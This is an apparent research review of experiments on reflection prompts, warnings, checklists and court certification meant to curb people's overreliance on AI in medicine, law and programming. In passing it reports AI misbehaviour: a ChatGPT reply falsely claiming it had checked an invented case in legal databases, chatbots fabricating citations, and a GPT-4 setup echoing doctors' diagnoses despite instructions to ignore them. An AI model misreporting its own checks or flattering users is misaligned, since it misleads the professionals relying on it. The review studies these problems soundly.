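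*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) tested a related approach on nearly 300 people writing essays with AI, using scaffolds that guide people through planning and checking their own thinking. After the first task, the scaffold group reported breaking the task into steps more than the control group did (4.03 against 3.24 on the rating scale). The groups did not clearly differ in how much they reported setting goals, monitoring their progress or judging whether they had met their goals. The scaffold group also rated the AI as less helpful (4.40 against 4.77). As in the meal experiment, the lower rating could reflect either annoyance or better judgment.

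### Better choices, better results and knowing the difference

A reflection prompt can improve what people accept from an AI, how good their finished work is, or how accurately they judge their own performance. The experiments suggest that prompts often improve some of these but not others.

Ordinary AI use can improve people's results and still leave them overestimating how well they did. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), 246 people used ChatGPT on logic problems from the LSAT. They scored three points higher than a reference population that worked without AI, but they overestimated their own scores by four points. A second study with 452 people replicated the result. In an experiment that Maier and colleagues cite, high-school students who practiced math with unrestricted ChatGPT did better during practice but worse on the exam,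 and they did not recognize that their performance had declined.

Prompts can likewise change what people do without changing what they notice. AI Watchdog's dismissible warning led people to follow fewer manipulative recommendations, but not to flag more of them or report more manipulation afterwards. Noticing manipulation also offered little protection. People flagged the chatbot's claims to human experiences more often than any other dark pattern, yet still followed 73% of the recommendations that came with those claims. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, the messages improved test scores but did not significantly change how well people assessed themselves.

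Users' own opinions are a poor guide to which prompts work. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study rated the combination of assumption and what-if questions as the most helpful, but it did not make their feedback significantly more accurate than having no questions. Confidence can also be misleading. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, people's confidence rose more when they made the wrong decision about whether to rely on the AI than when they made the right one. An interface that leaves people to turn on prompts when they feel unsure would therefore miss many cases where they need one.

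The most important outcome depends on whether the user can check the answer. A writer who can check a draft against its sources needs a prompt that improves her choices, and her ability to estimate how many errors she caught matters little. Someone who can't check the answer benefits more from an accurate sense of his own uncertainty, which may lead him to ask a person who can.

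## Do reflection prompts help doctors and patients who use AI?

Doctors can judge medical advice better than most people who ask an AI for it, so a reflection prompt is more likely to help them. They also need some protection, because wrong advice has misled even experienced doctors in experiments.

### How much harm wrong advice does

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A simulated AI system suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

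| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Nobody rated the images without a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. Some of the 12 images may have been hard, but that is unlikely to explain a drop of 36 to 60 points.

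Experience protected readers more in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. The AI marked an aneurysm on some scans that had none. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times, though each figure comes from just 30 readings.

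Doctors can also miss what the AI misses. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers examined 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The system failed to mark a cancer in 14 of the cases. The median reader caught 71% of those cancers alone and 39% with the AI, and the readers' eyes rested on the images slightly less when they used it. They dismissed the system's false alarms more often than they had dismissed the same cases when reading alone, so they were not simply obeying it. A reflection prompt attached to the AI's marks cannot help readers catch the cancers it missed, because those cancers have no marks.

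Chatbots can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from short written descriptions and could look at ChatGPT's recommendation for each. Half of the doctors got sound recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

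The doctors did not have to consult ChatGPT, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The group given planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. The adjusted gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That is an average over six cases, and both groups got sound advice on three of them, so the gap on the other three was probably nearer 28 points. Some of that gap is the missing benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice, because no group worked without AI. The trial also can't show whether the training helped, since all the doctors had completed it, but it clearly wasn't enough to protect them from the planted errors.

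### The traffic-light trial

The same researchers then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 doctors trained in AI six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. The control group saw the recommendations alone. The treatment group also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a red, orange or green light.

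The rating was the average confidence of three AI models in the recommendation. The trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three rated advice from the same model. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%.

Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true effect could therefore range from barely noticeable to very large.

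Qazi and colleagues call the intervention a nudge, but the light also gives doctors information about which recommendations to doubt. A doctor could score higher by ignoring every recommendation with a red light, without thinking any harder. The red light might also have made doctors reconsider the case, as a reflection prompt is meant to. The trial cannot separate these explanations because it compared the whole intervention with no intervention. A third group that was only asked to double-check each recommendation would have shown how much the light's information contributed.

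The accuracy message probably contributed less to the effect. In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, telling doctors that an AI was 96% accurate seemed to make them doubt themselves when the AI began to fail.

The 7.6 points are also an average over all six cases, so they don't show which cases improved. If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, doctors scored about 15 points higher on those, which would be roughly half the loss in the earlier trial. But green or orange lights could have raised the average by encouraging doctors to accept sound advice, and a red light on sound advice could have lowered it. The registered aim is to test whether the nudge reduces acceptance of incorrect recommendations, but the primary outcome is the overall score, which can rise without any such reduction. The comparison by color of light, listed as a secondary aim, would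 be more informative.

The planted errors probably made the lights more reliable than they would be in a hospital. The researchers had altered the advice, so even GPT-5.1 may have rated it poorly. A model is less likely to detect a mistake it made itself, and other models may make the same one. When several models rate a recommendation as wrong, the system could withhold it. A light is most useful when the models' ratings are inconclusive and a doctor might know better.

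### Warnings and checklists

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a plain disclaimer on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses in each of three deliberately ambiguous cases. They could change their answer after reading feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that always argued for the other diagnosis. Half of them saw a prominent notice with the feedback: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

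The notice made no detectable difference. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with it and 15.3% without it. But this result is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds of changing with the notice runs from less than half to more than two and a half times the odds without it.

Kıyak and colleagues argue that the students already gave ChatGPT so little weight that a warning could not reduce it further. In earlier research on advice, people moved an average of about 30% of the way toward an adviser's opinion, but these students moved only 15%. This may be partly because they had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the feedback. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how warnings affect doctors who see the AI's answer first and usually follow it. It also did not measure overreliance, because both diagnoses were defensible, so changing one's mind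 was not a mistake.

Weak evidence suggests that the notice made students more likely to explain why they disagreed with ChatGPT. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned students did so, compared with 51% of the others (p = .059). Explaining a disagreement is a form of reflection, but here it came without any change in decisions.

Medicine also has a longer tradition of checklists meant to slow doctors down. O’Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested one called SLOW, without any AI. The name is a reminder to slow down, and its letters stand for four prompts:

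- **S**ure? This is aimed at overconfidence.
- **L**ook, lacking, link. The doctor checks what is there, what is missing and how the findings connect.
- **O**pposite. The doctor considers that the opposite might be true.
- **W**orst case. The doctor thinks of the most dangerous possibility, so as not to stop at the first plausible one.

Volunteers, mostly doctors, worked through ten online cases, each designed to trigger a particular bias. The treatment group had to complete the checklist after each case before moving on. They got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 in the control group.

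The trial was small because about three-quarters of the people who started it dropped out or gave unusable answers, leaving 76. Even so, the confidence interval rules out an improvement of more than 0.5 cases out of ten, and the researchers had hoped for about one. The checklist also didn't detectably slow people down, since the treatment group took about 25 minutes in total and the control group about 23. O'Sullivan and Schofield suggest that participants may have just clicked through the checklist to reach the next case.

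In separate interviews, 20 doctors and students talked through the cases aloud, most using the checklist. They liked it, and O'Sullivan and Schofield thought it led some of them to safer plans even when the diagnosis was still wrong. The interviewer's presence may explain part of this contrast, because it is harder to click through a checklist while someone is listening.

Some of the cases needed knowledge that a checklist cannot provide. Only one participant in the trial correctly answered a question that depended on how common a condition is. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review by Sánchez (2026), reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that interventions aimed only at bias have had inconsistent benefits. The traffic light and the checklist fit this pattern. Doctors' scores rose when the light gave them new information, whereas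 the checklist only prompted them to reconsider what they already knew.

### Should the doctor or the AI answer first?

Hospitals could routinely hide the AI's diagnosis until the doctor has entered their own. There is some evidence that this reduces deference to the AI. In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* and described by DHInsights (2026), primary care doctors and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from images with various kinds of AI help. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, both groups deferred to the AI more if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. The effect on doctors was particularly strong when the suggestion came with a written explanation.

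Doctors who defer less to AI do not always make better decisions. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared using AI before and after making a diagnosis. The trial involved 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up for collaboration. One group gave the AI the case and saw its analysis before writing their own. The other group diagnosed the case alone, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then revised. Both groups could see the AI's summary of where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed.

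| | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |

Doctors did better with AI than without it in either order, and the three-point difference between the orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, doctors who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better, by 8.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

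This is weak evidence against deciding first, because the AI alone scored just under 90%, compared with the doctors' 75%, so deferring to it more would usually raise a doctor's score. The researchers planted no errors, and the results don't show how often doctors in either group accepted a mistake. When an AI is right about nine times out of ten, a prompt that makes doctors slightly less willing to accept its advice can lower their accuracy even if it helps them reject the errors as intended.

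Underreliance is a risk in diagnosis. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnosis and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors who had access may have rejected good advice or asked for it badly. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, and the trade magazine article *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), in Medical Economics, lists comparisons in which newer systems outperformed doctors in diagnosis. Teaching doctors to resist AI advice does more harm as this gap grows.

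The group that answered first shows harm more directly, because Everett and colleagues could compare each doctor's answers before and after the doctor saw the AI's. Although scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases, they fell in 8%, so even a strong system led some doctors away from a better answer.

Everett and colleagues also found an unexpected problem: when doctors decide first, their answers can influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received the doctor's answers, compared with 3% when it went first. The researchers had told the model to ignore the doctor's answers, but language models tend to agree with their users. A doctor who reads such a list may think it independently confirms her diagnosis.

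An interface can avoid this and still have the doctor decide first. The AI could analyze the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and the screen could hide the analysis until the doctor has committed to an answer. This would keep the benefit of two independent opinions, which is the main reason for asking the doctor first. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

### Explanations in diagnosis

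Explanations can make an AI's mistakes more harmful, although they might protect doctors without slowing them down if they exposed those mistakes. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on 257 medical students who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Because the AI was right in 73% of cases, explanations raised accuracy by about 3.3 points on average. If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would improve average accuracy with any AI that was right more than 44% of the time. The researchers attribute the harm to the AI's ability to explain right and wrong answers equally persuasively.

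The form of an AI's explanation may matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, including scans. A control group worked without AI, while the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

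| Format | AI's first diagnosis right | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

*The ranges cover cases in which the explanation itself was right or wrong.*

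When the AI's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw it at the top of a list of five followed it far more often than radiologists who saw no list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so people stop considering anything else. Doctors learn to write out several possible diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early, but reading the AI's list may replace the thinking that writing their own requires.

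Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors. Radiologists did this better with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but there is little sign that they did it better than with a bare diagnosis, because they followed wrong advice about equally often in both formats. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, and radiologists accepted more of its right answers, which could explain much of the gain.

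The researchers' checks gave mixed results. Step-by-step reasoning still did best after they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's output was correct. But when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the bare diagnosis. The results are a good reason to use step-by-step reasoning in such a system, but only weak evidence that it makes doctors better at rejecting errors.

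An explanation's effect also depends on who reads it. Orson Xu, lead author of the skin lesion experiment, told MIT IMES, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". An expert can compare the explanation with what she already knows, but beginners, including most patients, may have nothing to compare it with.

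### Patients

Patients seem to have trouble telling good medical advice from bad when it is well written. DHInsights reports an MIT Media Lab study in which people read answers to common medical questions without knowing where they came from. Doctors wrote some of the answers and AI wrote the others, some of which contained errors or inappropriate recommendations. People preferred the AI's answers to the doctors', even when the AI was wrong. A disclaimer that the text comes from a fallible AI may do little about this, because the participants liked the text without knowing an AI had written it.

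Another approach is to make people reflect before they ask. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed either a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions to Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to ask it about various health problems. The analysis included 592 people.

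| | Intention to ask ChatGPT, higher-risk problems |
|---|---|
| No materials | 3.12 |
| Images | 2.69 |
| Animation | 2.42 |

The materials made no difference for lower-risk problems. This is encouraging because it suggests that people learned to distinguish between kinds of questions instead of just becoming warier of ChatGPT in general.

However, Ayre and colleagues measured intentions, and participants had just seen materials that made the desired answer fairly obvious. Someone with chest pain at two in the morning may still ask the chatbot. The trial also did not test what people do with a chatbot's answer. Asking chatbots less often is an improvement only if people ask someone better instead. If the man on a blood thinner takes the ibuprofen on a guess instead of asking the chatbot, he may well miss a warning.

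### What written cases leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignettes, image collections or questionnaires, which differ from medical practice in ways that especially affect reflection prompts. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case and no other patients waiting. A doctor with a full waiting room may be more tempted to accept the AI's answer, so a prompt could help her more, but she also has less time to follow it.

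In both Pakistani trials, half of the altered sets of advice were wrong. A doctor who meets several errors in an hour has a reason to stay alert and to heed a red light that is often justified. If the AI were wrong in one case in 20, there would be far fewer errors for the same light to catch, and it could make doctors doubt sound advice much more often.

Vignettes put no real patients at risk, and it is hard to predict how that affects doctors' use of AI advice. Doctors might check the advice more carefully when a real patient could die. They might also follow it more often, because a mistake made against it would be harder to justify.

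A vignette also contains all the relevant findings. Everett and colleagues point out that doctors normally have to gather these themselves by questioning and examining the patient and choosing tests. If this man doesn't mention his blood thinner, a chatbot can give a sensible answer about ibuprofen that is dangerous for him. Reflecting on the answer might not reveal the problem. A better prompt would be "What have you not told the AI?", which is closer to the "lacking" step of the SLOW checklist than to a warning about accuracy.

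Trials in real clinics have mostly tested the AI itself. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women in which AI support raised the number of cancers found at screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. Automation bias evidently did not cancel the benefit, even though smaller experiments with mammograms show that wrong suggestions mislead radiologists. The Swedish result doesn't contradict those experiments, because they use many more errors than a screening program would produce. But it suggests that a hospital should find out how often its doctors accept wrong advice before deciding that they need a prompt.

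Single-session experiments also cannot show what happens with repeated use. Doctors already override many routine software alerts, and they may start to ignore a light that helps in the first hour. Their skills may change as well. In a before-and-after study that Sánchez reviews, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterward. The study was not randomized, so something else may have caused the decline. If AI caused it, deciding first might help by keeping doctors practicing the judgment they need to catch the AI's mistakes, a benefit that a one-hour experiment cannot measure.

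## Would reflection prompts stop lawyers and judges from relying on wrong AI output?

Lawyers' overreliance on AI is unusually easy to detect because most of their filings are public and anyone with a good legal database can check whether a cited case exists. The first well-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 penalty in 2023 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

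When the lawyers used ChatGPT, every page carried the disclaimer "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" (Willison, 2023, *ChatGPT should include inline tips*). Willison also quotes a ChatGPT reply stating that it had double-checked one of the invented cases and found it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases, although it had access to neither.

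Willison proposed a more specific warning. When someone asked for precedents, a notice beside the reply would warn that ChatGPT was very likely to invent realistic cases. The AI Watchdog experiment gives some support to warnings about a particular reply, but Willison's design was a mock-up that nobody had tested on lawyers.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026). *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) puts the total at over 2,293. People representing themselves account for most of the American entries, but those involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.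 *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October.

Many of these decisions end in a warning or a modest payment. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and a median payment of $3,000 where the database gave a dollar figure. Some penalties are much heavier. On 24 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer, partly for dishonesty about four invented cases, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). When a federal court asked for copies of the four cases, she filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. The federal court also found she had misrepresented seven real cases.

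### Certification as a reflection prompt

The American Bar Association's 2024 guidance on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, advises lawyers to understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and to verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. They may check a tool's output less if earlier testing gives them good reason to rely on it. Williams objects that lawyers lack the evidence to follow this advice, because nobody has systematically measured how often each tool fails at each legal task. So a lawyer with one hour left before a deadline doesn't know whether to spend it checking the quotations or the legal reasoning.

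Some courts go further and require a signed statement. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked any AI-drafted language "using print reporters or traditional legal databases", as quoted by TaxProf Blog (2023). The Florida Supreme Court adopted a statewide approach to certification in 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026). New York's court system published a model rule, effective 1 June 2026, that individual judges may adopt. Under it, a signature certifies that the signer has carefully reviewed any AI-assisted filing and made sure it contains no invented cases or statutes.

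Other judges doubt that such orders are worthwhile. Vaquill reports that the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule but declined to adopt it. An Illinois magistrate judge withdrew his order after almost a year because he found it unnecessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* argues that some orders are vague about which technologies they cover and may discourage lawyers from using helpful tools.

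A certificate is a cognitive forcing function, since the lawyer has to sign it before filing. Unlike most of the prompts in the experiments described so far, it is backed by penalties. But a lawyer can sign it without checking the filing, as easily as someone can click through a checklist. Starr's wording is better than a general promise to review the filing because it specifies how to check and rules out asking the chatbot.

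A certificate at signing may also come too late. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit explained that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a brief, not when they use AI to research or draft it. That makes signing the natural time, legally, for a certificate. But by then the argument may depend on an invented case, and the deadline may be close. A prompt during drafting would come when the mistake is easier to fix.

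Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that under federal Rule 11, a lawyer's signature has long certified that a filing rests on a reasonable inquiry. The new certificates mostly add a reminder about AI to that duty, which already carries penalties. Comparing courts with and without the certificates would therefore be a fairly good test of whether the reminder works.

No such comparison seems to have been published. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that certification has failed, mainly because courts keep finding invented cases. The argument that a careless lawyer will sign one more statement as carelessly as the last is plausible, but the growing number of invented cases can't establish that certification has failed, because the use of AI has grown too. Williams cites a survey in which the share of legal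 professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in a year. Williams also cites a sample of 1,600 federal complaints, in which software flagged AI-written text in about 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from 2026.

If AI-written filings really did increase 18-fold, and certificates halved the share that contained invented cases, the number of filings with invented cases would still rise ninefold. The American entries involving lawyers rose faster, about 15-fold between 2024 and 2025, but judges and opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting invented cases. The database does not show how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

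A better study would check every citation in a sample of filings from before and after a court adopted a certification rule, and compare the change with the change in courts that did not adopt one. New York's model rule could make this easier because some judges may adopt it while others in the same court do not.

Individual cases show that reminders can fail even when the stakes are obvious. Williams describes a law firm where a lawyer filed invented material despite a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output. In a case described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, a court ordered a lawyer to explain why it should not sanction him for false citations, and his response contained more of them. It is hard to think of a stronger prompt than that order. But databases of failures leave out lawyers who read a certificate, checked the brief and deleted an invented case, so they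 can't show how often reminders work.

Seeing invented cases might make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 law students in India. Those who had encountered fabricated citations said they checked AI output more often, but this could also be because students who check more find more fabrications.

### Experiments with law students and risk scores

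Randomized studies of legal work have compared AI tools more than ways of presenting their answers. In 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues reported a trial in which law students completed legal tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources before it answers. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work. Students using o1-preview handed in some invented material, while those using Vincent AI handed in about as much as those without AI. The choice of tool evidently affects how much invented material ends up in legal work, but the trial did not test a reflection prompt.

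Williams finds that existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how likely people are to notice the failures. Reflection prompts are supposed to make people more likely to notice, but for now their effect on lawyers can only be inferred from experiments on doctors, students and paid online workers. The medical evidence suggests that a lawyer would gain more from a signal about which citation to doubt than from a general request to be careful.

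Judges in many American courts also receive an algorithm's estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. In 2019 the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested ways of presenting such estimates to Mechanical Turk workers, who made predictions about defendants and loan applicants. In one version, the workers made their own prediction first, then saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their prediction.

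Some of the designs improved predictions, but participants judged the accuracy of the score and of their own predictions poorly under all of them, and did not adjust their reliance to how well the score performed. Doctors had similar difficulty in the heart-sound experiment. Green and Chen's participants were not judges, who have more experience with defendants and have to justify their decisions.

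A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, varied whether a judge received a risk score. Kosuke Imai and colleagues found in preliminary data that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. If a judge gives a score little weight, there is little overreliance for a reflection prompt to correct, and the prompt could make underreliance worse.

Risk scores are also much harder to check than citations. A judge can look up the cases a chatbot cites, but no database shows whether a defendant will return to court, so having the judge decide before seeing the score is one of the few reflection prompts available. In a survey cited by Williams, more than 60% of 112 federal judges said they used at least one AI tool, and 30% said they used AI for legal research.

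Judges' mistakes can do more damage than lawyers', because a mistake in an order takes legal effect. Charlotin's database includes a case in which Georgia's highest court vacated a trial court's order. It lists both the prosecutor and the judge as the source of the AI material. In another entry, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on nonexistent authorities. An opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to find errors in a brief before a judge relies on it, but nobody with that incentive reviews a draft order, although a judge's clerks may check it.

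### A brief with 20 citations

Suppose AI helped a lawyer write a brief with 20 citations, and one of the cited cases is invented. Before she files the brief, the screen shows the question "Have you verified these?"

The question doesn't identify which citation she should doubt. She may click "Yes" because she has read the brief and it looked right. If the question makes her check five of the 20 citations at random, she has a one in four chance of finding the invented case. She has to look up all 20 to be certain of finding it. The question also doesn't give her any more time. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) notes that lawyers have told courts they lacked the time to check AI-generated citations carefully.

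Software can look up all 20 for her. CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, offers developers a service that compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million in its records. It flags the ones it can't find, which will include the invented case. An easier way to check helps her more here than a prompt to think harder would.

The lookup will probably flag some real cases too. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found 132 correct citations in their test material that returned nothing on CourtListener. By a rough calculation from the size of their dataset, that is at least one correct citation in eight. The lawyer might see three or four flags, only one of them for the invented case, and would have to check them all in a commercial database. This is much less work than checking 20 citations, but a lawyer without a subscription may not be able to do it.

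An invented case can also have a real case's reference number. For example, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson describe a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but that number belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A tool that checks only whether the number exists would miss the error.

Another of the 20 citations might be to a real case that does not support the lawyer's argument. In one filing, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for what a plaintiff must show about the content and origin of a defamatory statement. The case exists but does not address that point. A lookup would find the case and would not flag a problem. The lawyer might even take the match as a sign that the citation is sound, and read the case less carefully than she would have without the tool.

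| Error in the citation | Does a lookup catch it? | Share caught by an AI checker |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Yes | Over 80% |
| The name and number belong to different cases | Only if the tool compares them | Over 80% |
| The page number is wrong | No | 53% |
| The quotation is inaccurate | No | 95% |
| The case does not support the claim | No | 83% |

*The AI checker was GPT-5 with tools for searching legal databases and the web. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested it mainly on errors they had planted in excerpts from real briefs.*

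An AI checker can go beyond a lookup by reading the cases, but it raises many false alarms. Only 41% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained one of the known errors. The figure was 76% for Claude Code, an AI agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but it caught only 63% of the errors, compared with 84% for GPT-5. Half of the excerpts taken from briefs contained a planted error. In briefs with fewer errors, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

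Citations are hard to check partly because free databases often lack page numbers. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) removed this obstacle by giving AI models the text of the cited page or case. The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when Verma substituted an unrelated case. When only the page number within the right case was changed, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept a page because it discussed the same topic, even when it did not support the claim. Instructing the models to verify support on the cited page made them catch more of these errors but also reject more sound citations.

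Even an imperfect checker could direct the lawyer's attention better than a general question. In Verma's test on briefs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly flagged 12% of sound citations, which would be about two of the 18 in her brief. She could read those closely, along with any bad citations it caught. The flags would show her where to look, like the traffic light in the medical trial. But she might stop reading the cases without flags, and some of those citations may also be wrong.

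Another option is a question that she can answer only by doing the check, such as "Which sentence in this case supports your claim?" The National Law Review article proposes something similar for courts. Lawyers would have to file a copy of every case they cite, and the filing system would reject any brief with a copy missing. The article argues that nobody could produce a copy of an invented case. But the lawyers in *Mata* did produce text for the invented decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. So the system would need to compare each copy with an official record, and even then it would accept a real case that the lawyer had misrepresented.

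None of these tools would show the lawyer what the brief has left out. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes left out good arguments made in earlier filings or conceded points unnecessarily. Williams argues that a reviewer can find a missing authority only by redoing the work, because nothing in the draft shows that it is missing. Deciding first might help more with this problem than with invented cases. A lawyer who listed her main arguments and authorities before opening the AI's draft would notice if the draft omitted one of them.

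## Do confirmations and reflection prompts help programmers who use AI?

Programmers have an advantage over lawyers because they can often check AI output by running it. But if they only test whether a sign-up page creates an account, the test won't show that the page stores passwords insecurely.

Programmers rely on AI at three moments, and a mistake usually does more harm at each successive one. Suppose a programmer uses AI to add a sign-up page to a shop's website. If she accepts suggested code that saves passwords as readable text, the flaw is typically still in a draft, and she can fix it in minutes. If she then merges the finished change into the code that her team shares and the shop runs, a thief who gets into the database can read every customer's password, and removing the code later won't undo the theft. She may also use a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands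 itself. If she lets it run a command that deletes the customer database, the harm is immediate, and without a backup it is permanent.

### How often programmers catch the AI's mistakes

Estimates of how often AI code contains security flaws vary widely. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test that 45% of AI-written samples failed, and a scan that detected a known type of weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 public files attributed to AI. The two figures measure different things, and people may have corrected some of the public files before publishing them.

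People write insecure code too, so neither figure shows that AI makes software less secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) gave 159 developers a web programming task that included user accounts. Participants used no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini, or the paid version. The researchers looked for five common kinds of security flaw and found no significant difference between the groups, though more experienced programmers wrote more secure code. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect of AI but could have missed a small one. The researchers also asked everyone at the start to pay attention to security, a reminder programmers don't usually get.

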